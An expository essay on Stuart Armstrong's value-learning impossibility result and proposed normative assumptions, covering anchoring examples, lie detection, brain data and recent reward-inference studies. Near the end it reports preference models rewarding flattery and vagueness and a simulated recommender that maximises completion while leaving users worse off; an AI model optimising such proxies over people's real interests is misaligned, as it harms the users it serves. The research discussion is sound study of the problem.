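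H watches one of two film scenes. In the first, someone wonders what to pay for a bar of chocolate and spins a wheel, which stops at £0.01 or £100. In the second, someone bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. H then names a price for the same bar. H offers £1 if the wheel stopped at £0.01 or the bar had no nuts, and £3 if the wheel stopped at £100 or the bar had nuts.

After the wheel scene, H's modeller sends the assessor only the question of what the bar is worth. The number still affects the price, because the assessor saw the film too. After the nut scene, the modeller sends the same question, along with whether there are nuts. Armstrong adds the normative assumption that a key variable the modeller doesn't pass on is irrelevant to the agent's reward. It follows that anchoring is a bias in H, and that H's liking for nuts is probably a preference.

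A second agent, H′, names the same prices, but its modeller passes on the number from the wheel and leaves out the nuts. Under the same assumption, H′ has a genuine preference about wheels and an irrational weakness for nuts. Armstrong accepts this conclusion. The two agents have the same policy, so an observer can tell them apart only by looking inside them. Even then, the observer must already know which part is the modeller and what its signals mean, both of which Armstrong stipulates.

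In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong explains that H′ still sounds absurd because people judge it as though it were human. He proposes a further normative assumption, that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about them. For example, if somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, you can tell without a brain scan that he is probably angry with you, and he would most likely agree. The assumption works for H, whose preferences are what people expect, but fails for H′.

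Researchers often rely on this assumption without noticing. They choose scenarios and adjust a model until its agent seems suitably human, and may think of this as technical tuning. *Is my result wrong* gives the example of programmers who build a clickbait detector by collecting examples, training a neural network, and adjusting its settings until the results look decent. Clickbait is something people click on but don't really want to read, so the programmers' own ideas about wants and weaknesses decide both which examples they collect and when the results look decent. Armstrong doesn't object to this, but he expects such detectors to generalise badly, because people's judgements of each other are only reliable in fairly typical situations.

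### Bidding for chocolate

Armstrong claims that biases and preferences carry more information than behaviour. His 2021 example illustrates this with a chocolate auction in which bidders do best by bidding what the chocolate is worth to them. The bidder values her favourite kind at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before each sale the announcer mentions an irrelevant number, either 60, which raises her bid by €10, or 0, which lowers it by €10. The announcer also describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour".

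A bidder who prefers milk chocolate and is prone to anchoring would make the bids in the table. So would a bidder who prefers dark chocolate, if she had a second bias that made her add €10 whenever she heard "sweet" and subtract €10 whenever she heard "sour".

| Announcement | Bid | If she prefers milk | If she prefers dark and the words sway her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, "sweet" | €50 | 40 + 10 | 30 + 10 + 10 |
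| 0, "sweet" | €30 | 40 − 10 | 30 + 10 − 10 |
| 60, "sour" | €40 | 30 + 10 | 40 − 10 + 10 |
| 0, "sour" | €20 | 30 − 10 | 40 − 10 − 10 |

Either bidder might also have no anchoring bias. She might instead get €10 worth of satisfaction from naming a price close to a number she has just heard. Similarly, chocolate might really taste better to her when somebody calls it sweet. There are thus two readings of the number and three of the words (no effect, a bias or a real pleasure), which makes six accounts of the same four bids. Picking one takes log₂(6), or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids don't contain. A helper's choice of account matters because she would be happiest with milk chocolate under two of them, dark chocolate under another two, and dark chocolate that somebody has described as sweet under the remaining two.

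An obvious experiment is to let her choose the number. If she enjoys bidding close to it, she should ask for 0 so she can enjoy a low price. If anchoring is a bias and she knows about it, she should ask for the amount she would have bid anyway. If she doesn't know about it, she might pick at random. If she does either of the last two, the enjoyment explanation fits her choice only if we add a reward for choosing numbers that way, and it starts to look contrived.

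Armstrong replies that it looks contrived to us because we already assume that she wants money, is fairly efficient at keeping it, and either can correct for the anchor or believes it to be irrelevant. Replacing "sour" with "full-bodied" would be another good experiment, but only for someone who knows which word sounds nicer. He considers all of these assumptions true of humans, in the sense that we would want a machine to use them, but the machine doesn't learn them by watching auctions. Once it has them, the experiments become informative again, and it could use a few assumptions about money to answer many questions about chocolate.

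### Asking people

A simpler idea is to ask people what they value and assume they answer truthfully, but people lie and misjudge themselves. The second *Normative assumptions* post considers training a system on a database of statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths. But the labels are human statements too. Someone who says "I am not racist" may be no more reliable when adding that the previous statement was true, and if other people do the labelling, their own biases determine whose biases are counted. Armstrong expects a definition of human values built this way to fail hideously in unusual cases, though he would not call it useless.

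*Using lying to detect human values* proposes a method that doesn't need labelled values. People who claim values they don't hold often grimace and hesitate, much as they do when lying about facts. One could train a system to spot lies about facts, where the truth can be checked, and then apply it to statements about values. The normative assumption is that the two kinds of lying resemble each other. A commenter pointed out that many people who profess values they don't act on aren't lying. They sincerely believe that they are kind and love animals, and overlook everything they do to the contrary, so a lie detector wouldn't flag them.

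Even deciding which statements are sincere requires an assumption. In *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, Armstrong imagines an alien researcher whose own species is most honest in public and under strong emotion. She assumes that humans are the same, and finds evidence that seems to confirm it. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, and their obsequious behaviour towards the powerful fits the praise better than the mockery. If someone calmly takes her aside to explain her mistake, she discounts the explanation because it is calm and private. She may even politely agree, since by her standards a calm agreement commits her to nothing. An emotional public correction would hardly help either, because it would look staged.

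One reader partly agreed with the alien, arguing that strong emotion can free people to say things they would otherwise hold back. Another thought experimental psychologists could settle the question by finding facts that people have reason to lie about and checking when they tell the truth. The reply was that psychologists start with roughly the same theory of mind as everyone else. That is correct, but the test would still give the alien some evidence about factual honesty. To apply it to values, she would also need the assumption that the lie detector requires.

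In 2017 Armstrong preferred to begin with emotions and narratives. Designers would first identify the ones that people consider important and train a system to recognise them. After that, the system would study people's answers, ask its own questions and receive corrections. He concedes that this still relies on humans answering questions, because someone has to label the emotions. His hunch, which is plausible, is that a system given these categories should be less likely to settle on a bizarre interpretation than one that invents its own, because the categories would give the system information about what people regard as important and what they regard as accidental.

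By July 2018 Armstrong found the collection of assumptions rather ad hoc. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* unifies them by treating regret, truthful statements and emotions as ways of reaching the internal models that people use to judge themselves and each other. Often these are only fragments of models, such as the passing thought "he's being silly". Regret is especially useful because it shows a gap between what someone's model led them to expect and what happened.

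A designer could then extract the assumptions that people already use instead of inventing new ones. Armstrong recommends this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, where he calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". A commenter asked why it should be easier to learn how people infer values than to learn the values themselves. Armstrong answered that the method of inference works for everyone, while one person's values don't reveal anybody else's. The commenter granted that this might save computing power, but saw no other gain, because the method is just as hard to identify as the values. For example, when Ann says that Kay is being silly, her remark is itself behaviour, and a machine needs some reason to treat it as a judgement about Kay. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the preferences, but did not think either problem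 was insoluble.

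## Brain data, human speech and how much must be assumed

Many of Armstrong's critics accept that behaviour alone does not determine a person's values, but they think this hardly matters. They argue that an AI system could also use brain data and what people say, and that its designers could build in some common sense.

### Looking inside the agent

H and H′, the two agents who named the same prices for chocolate, differed only internally, so looking inside the agents seems like a good idea. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists this as one way to avoid the impossibility result.

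Armstrong's 2020 post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an observer can run the agent in any situation but can't look inside it, and so learns its policy. White-box access also reveals the algorithm. Structured white-box access adds labels for what the parts do, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". A commenter compared the levels to a robot's software. A black box is a compiled program that one can only test, a white box is source code with random strings in place of all the names, and a structured white box is the source code with the names restored.

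Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity works well for choosing among the many algorithms that produce the same policy, but it doesn't work for restoring the names of an algorithm's modules. Suppose the observer knows only that beliefs and preferences both respond to observations and both feed the action selector. Swapping the two labels gives a diagram that fits just as well. The observer could also shrink both modules to wires that pass information along, and call everything else the action selector. This is simpler because it requires fewer boundaries, and it is almost the same as the indifferent planner.

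Richer definitions rule out some of these labellings. Preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, for example, and a sudden change in them often accompanies a personal crisis. But the algorithm doesn't contain these definitions, so someone has to supply them.

One commenter thought that a good description of an agent would separate its preferences from its skills, because modular programs are shorter. For example, when hockey teams switch ends for the second period, a description that separates their skills from their goals needs only one change. The switch is useful evidence because it shows the same planner working with two different rewards, which one person's policy never does. But it does not settle the sign of the reward, because a team that wanted the puck in its own net and was perfectly bad at getting it there would also change direction. Armstrong replied that a separation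 that comes easily to humans may or may not be simple for an agent without their theory of mind, and that this was worth investigating empirically.

Another reader asked whether a simulation of every particle in Armstrong's brain would reveal his preferences. Armstrong said it would not without further assumptions. The reader objected that people know their own preferences, so the information must be somewhere in their brains. That seems right, but the information still has to be interpreted. The reader came to agree that the proposal did not remove the problem, because someone would still have to specify which part of the brain's activity counts as feeling that one has values. Armstrong did expect brain data to help. If designers can point to a region and call it a pleasure centre, they can probably manage with fewer labels.

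### Whether preferences are facts

The commenter Veedrac thought Armstrong had proved something about mathematical functions, not about people. Veedrac argued that simplicity might fail to distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R) as functions, yet still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes and always fails. Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that an agent's preferences are an interpretation an observer chooses, rather than a fact about the agent.

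Armstrong compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The stance works well for predicting the outcome when the program AlphaZero plays Go, though physics works better for planets. Dennett's stance is meant for prediction, so predicting well justifies it. Armstrong wants to find out which values to satisfy, and good predictions don't show that an observer has identified them correctly. He thinks people confuse the two purposes because they use the same inherited mental machinery for both. That machinery makes "Thor is angry" seem a simple explanation of lightning, though it is much more complex than electromagnetism.

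Veedrac replied that anyone who denied Veedrac's preference for a happy life over one of pure agony would be "factually wrong". Temperature is real even though people can represent it with any numbers, including numbers that fall as things get hotter. Similarly, the arbitrary choices in a reward function might only be choices about how to model preferences that are themselves real. Armstrong still denied that a generic outside observer would find any specific preferences in people. He thought it was enough that people have them in a subjective sense, which their own empathy and reflection help to define. Veedrac then asked about a superintelligent observer that fully understood conscious experience.

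Such an observer would know something that behaviour does not reveal. If it could tell that stabbing causes agony, it would have a good reason to reject the reversed pair. But it would still have to work out how feelings relate to wants. The salad-eater may enjoy her Friday cake more than anything else she eats all week and sincerely wish she hadn't ordered it. Knowing how much she enjoys it doesn't tell a helper whether to go by her enjoyment or her wish. A commenter on Armstrong's original post wanted biology to settle such questions, so that pressing X damages H if it lowers H's evolutionary fitness, but that test would count contraception as damage.

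Economists have had a similar dispute. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, with no reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not follow him, and a psychological reading now dominates, though philosophers still argue about it. Samuelson's definition would remove Armstrong's puzzle, but no choice could then count as a mistake, because whatever the salad-eater orders on Friday would be what she prefers.

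### What people say

The commenter who raised the knife and sandwich example pointed out to Armstrong that people, unlike H, can consider a statement about their own values and approve or reject it. A system could therefore look for a reward function that fits what people say as well as what they do.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on how reliably a procedure can choose the best action for someone from records about her alone. Suppose two possible worlds produce exactly the same kind of records, however long the records are, but the best action for her differs between them. A procedure that sees only the records must behave the same way in both worlds. Its chances of picking the right action in each therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. Interventions, justified restrictions on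 the possible worlds, and direct, reliable declarations of preference can help.

A declaration is part of the person's policy, and every compatible pair of planner and reward function predicts it, so the policy alone can't show whether the declaration is reliable. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar point about the comparisons that developers use to train language models. A person who prefers answer A to answer B may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, may have misunderstood the options, or may be trying to influence how the AI behaves in future.

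The alien researcher who trusts public, emotional speech over calm, private speech misreads all the declarations it hears, though it has plenty of them. One reader of that story suggested ignoring talk and observing how the other species trades and where it spends its energy. Armstrong replied that an alien who studied humans this way might conclude that they don't want to be rich, since they pass up so many chances to profit. The reader answered that people may not have noticed those chances, just as spilled sugar doesn't attract every ant within ten miles, even though ants like sugar. The reader added that the alien could point out a chance and see whether people took it. Armstrong agreed that such allowances were necessary, but said that the number of assumptions was growing, since the alien now had to distinguish between ignorance, indifference and poor planning.

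Another reader doubted that the story had much to do with AI, because designers have to label some examples as good or bad anyway, and the system could learn from those labels whom to trust. Armstrong also expects designers to supply labels, but he doubts that a few will be enough.

### Would a few obvious constraints be enough?

Armstrong told the commenter with the sandwich example that ruling out absurd rewards one by one amounted to writing the right reward function by hand. The commenter was more optimistic, and compared Armstrong's theorem to finding that zero doesn't solve an equation and concluding that the equation must be very hard. In the commenter's view, simplicity was only one constraint, and plenty of other natural ones remained.

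Asked to write some down, the commenter proposed scoring each pair by adding four terms:

1. how well the planner and reward together predict what the person does and doesn't do
2. the total reward for actions the person took, minus the total for actions the person avoided
3. a small penalty for a complicated planner
4. a large penalty for a complicated reward

Suppose the salad-eater now has salad six days a week and cake on Fridays, and the dish she turns down each day counts as the action she avoided. Every compatible pair gets the full score on the first term. On the second, the intended reward scores 6 − 1 = 5 over the week and the reversed reward scores −5, so the rule easily rejects the reversed pair. This success comes from the assumption that people mostly do what they want.

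But the rational pair's reward, which favours cake on Fridays, scores 7. The rule can still choose the intended reward if the penalty for mentioning Fridays is more than two points, but the lead grows by two points every week while the penalty stays the same. Unless someone adjusts the weights, the system will eventually infer that she really wants the cake. The commenter expected to have to patch the proposal, and Armstrong had predicted that such constraints would look trickier once someone made them explicit.

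Another participant warned that any such assumption would be wrong in some cases. If people's actions are making a dystopia more likely for reasons they don't understand, a system that assumes they are good at getting what they want may infer that they want the dystopia. The commenter found this interesting but didn't think it was a strong argument against inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong wasn't arguing against the method; he said "I want to make it work" and described the theorem as an obstacle he was trying to get round. He and the commenter still disagreed about whether the rewards left after applying a few constraints would be safe.

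The commenter has a good case in narrow domains where the goal is clear, though few parts of life are like that. Rawat and Rust explain that a policy does not determine an agent's reward, beliefs and patience all at once, but that researchers can sometimes take one of them as known. A server in tennis, for example, presumably wants to win the game. If economists take that reward as given and restrict the form of the beliefs, they can infer what the server believes.

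*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that what an observer can learn about people who are still finding out what they like depends on how strong the observer's assumptions are. The paper's example is someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice eventually vanishes, the observer can learn which option is best for her by guessing whatever she chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values the other options, and for any method there is a learner on whom its total error keeps growing in proportion to time. If the observer instead assumes that she is noisily rational, with a known amount of noise and increasingly accurate estimates of her own rewards, the observer can infer the relative values from how often she chooses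 each option. Neither assumption fits someone who gives in every Friday for the rest of her life.

Researchers can also estimate values and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models told what to prioritise. The joint estimates predicted new choices better than the assumption that the models pursued those priorities optimally. They also did better, by a smaller margin, than a version that allowed for errors but kept the priorities fixed. The paper acknowledges that the differences might reflect the tasks or the assumed form of the model rather than preferences that really differ from the instructions. Researchers studying people have no such instructions to compare their estimates with.

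### The 2019 research agenda

Armstrong's own attempt to get around the theorem is a 2019 research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview page, *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI system does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions.

The agenda begins with partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect within a person's mental model. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives examples such as "this painting is better than that one" and "I don't like getting punched". A system can draw out more of them by asking about brief hypothetical situations, but it has to choose its questions carefully because they can create new preferences. Some questions also bring in several preferences at once, such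 as whether ten firefighters should have gone into Notre-Dame during the fire to save a relic if there was a 10 percent chance that all of them would die.

The system then extends each partial preference to other situations, weights it by how strongly the person holds it, and adds the results. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of other preferences. The outcome is a utility function, which gives every possible world a single score. Suppose a man wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected. The system would keep his wishes for happiness and respect but steer him away from the date.

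This avoids the theorem because mental models are part of a person's internal workings, not the policy. Armstrong acknowledges that treating their contents as preferences is itself a normative assumption. He put the chance of reaching safe AI by this route at at least 10 percent. He later applied the procedure to a simple agent in *Full toy model for preference learning* and came to suspect that there was a cleaner way to combine the preferences.

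*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the plan has too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition improved when large models replaced hand-designed features, and value learning might improve in the same way. But the critic does not think a larger predictive model would be enough. Human values belong to a level of description above biology and below population statistics, and training for prediction alone pushes a model towards finer detail.

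The critic also worries about preferences about preferences. People often say things about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them, and these remarks matter a great deal because they affect how much weight everything else gets. The agenda has some protection, because a weakly held principle need not override a strong attachment to a particular person, but that protection is weaker for a fanatic, who holds principles strongly.

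### Optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

In 2020 Armstrong described two ways the search for assumptions might turn out. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational", are enough for an algorithm to learn the human theory of mind and infer the rest. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even a large collection of examples cannot separate them. Racial bias and hindsight bias have little in common with anchoring, and some biases may resemble preferences more than they resemble each other. Gorman and Armstrong are closer to the pessimistic view, at least about writing the assumptions by hand. They think a full list would be prohibitively complex, and expect programmers to try some assumptions, see what the system does, and revise them.

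One commenter hoped to reduce the number of labels by comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their statements, and a system could treat such gaps as signs of bias. Someone would still have to tell the system whether to trust the actions or the statements.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, come close to testing the optimistic scenario. They cite Mindermann and Armstrong's result and conclude that a system must either assume how rewards produce behaviour or learn it from examples with known rewards. They trained a neural network on 1,280 tasks for a simulated robot arm, giving it, for each task, 100 demonstrations and the true reward in 10,000 randomly chosen states. The network then had to infer the reward in new tasks from demonstrations alone, and a second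 system learned to act on the inferred reward.

The system could learn from very bad demonstrations. In one experiment, the demonstrating arm only reached towards where an object should go and never picked it up. The system still closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for a system trained on the true reward, while methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. With labels, the system also did nearly as well as possible when the arm reached for a consistently wrong place, even the mirror image of the right one, which is much like the reversed pair.

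The labels came from a simulator, though, and the new demonstrators had the same failings as the ones in training. Nobody has a record of what thousands of real people truly wanted. The method also needed a lot of data. With demonstrations that circled the wrong place, cutting the training data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each lowered the score for moving an object from 0.78 to 0.02. This seems to count against the hope that a few examples will be enough, though the network began with no knowledge of people.

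### Language models as a source of assumptions

In October 2021 Armstrong proposed taking preferences from psychology papers, real and hypothetical. Language models now learn from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people constantly explain each other's wants and mistakes. These explanations are the sort of labels he asked for, and nobody had to write them for this purpose. *From Weights to Words* (2026) finds that models pick up useful prior beliefs from this text, since they reliably give reasonable explanations when asked why someone made a choice. This favours the optimistic scenario, at least for ordinary choices.

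Researchers have disputed whether such abilities amount to a theory of mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence, much of it from models that are now old. GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below humans on one set of tests, and earlier models failed on altered versions of familiar puzzles, such as one with a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when the puzzle stated explicitly that the person could see into the bag, which suggests that the models lacked knowledge about bags, not necessarily about minds. For Armstrong's purposes, whether a model's judgements agree with those of humans in unfamiliar cases matters more than what produces them.

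A model trained specifically to predict human preferences can still disagree with them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested whether preference models, which developers use to score answers on people's behalf, favour features such as flattery, padding and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with human preferences. A system that optimised the models' scores would therefore give people more of these features, even though people slightly disliked them.

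A machine could predict human judgements perfectly without being guided by them. One reader of the critique of Armstrong's agenda argued that object recognition already consists of learning human preferences about how to sort images. The critic replied that one could equally call it learning human *behaviour* at sorting images, and that a machine would fail if it only gave the answers humans would give to moral questions, because it would repeat their errors when the aim was to learn what they meant.

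In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong imagines a superintelligence that has read all of social science, predicts people perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational. It would know that people call anchoring a bias, because that is a fact about what people say. But it would use that judgment to decide what to do for them only if its designers built that in.

A simulation by Gorman and Armstrong shows how much difference this step can make. Two recommendation systems chose daily videos for 150 simulated users, and both had complete information about each user's tastes and weaknesses. The first picked whatever the user was most likely to watch to the end. Users finished about 77 percent of its choices but were worse off than if they had done something else, averaging −2.4 on a scale where other activities counted as 0. The second picked the video that best matched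 the user's tastes. Users finished only about 46 percent of its choices, but their average score was about +3.
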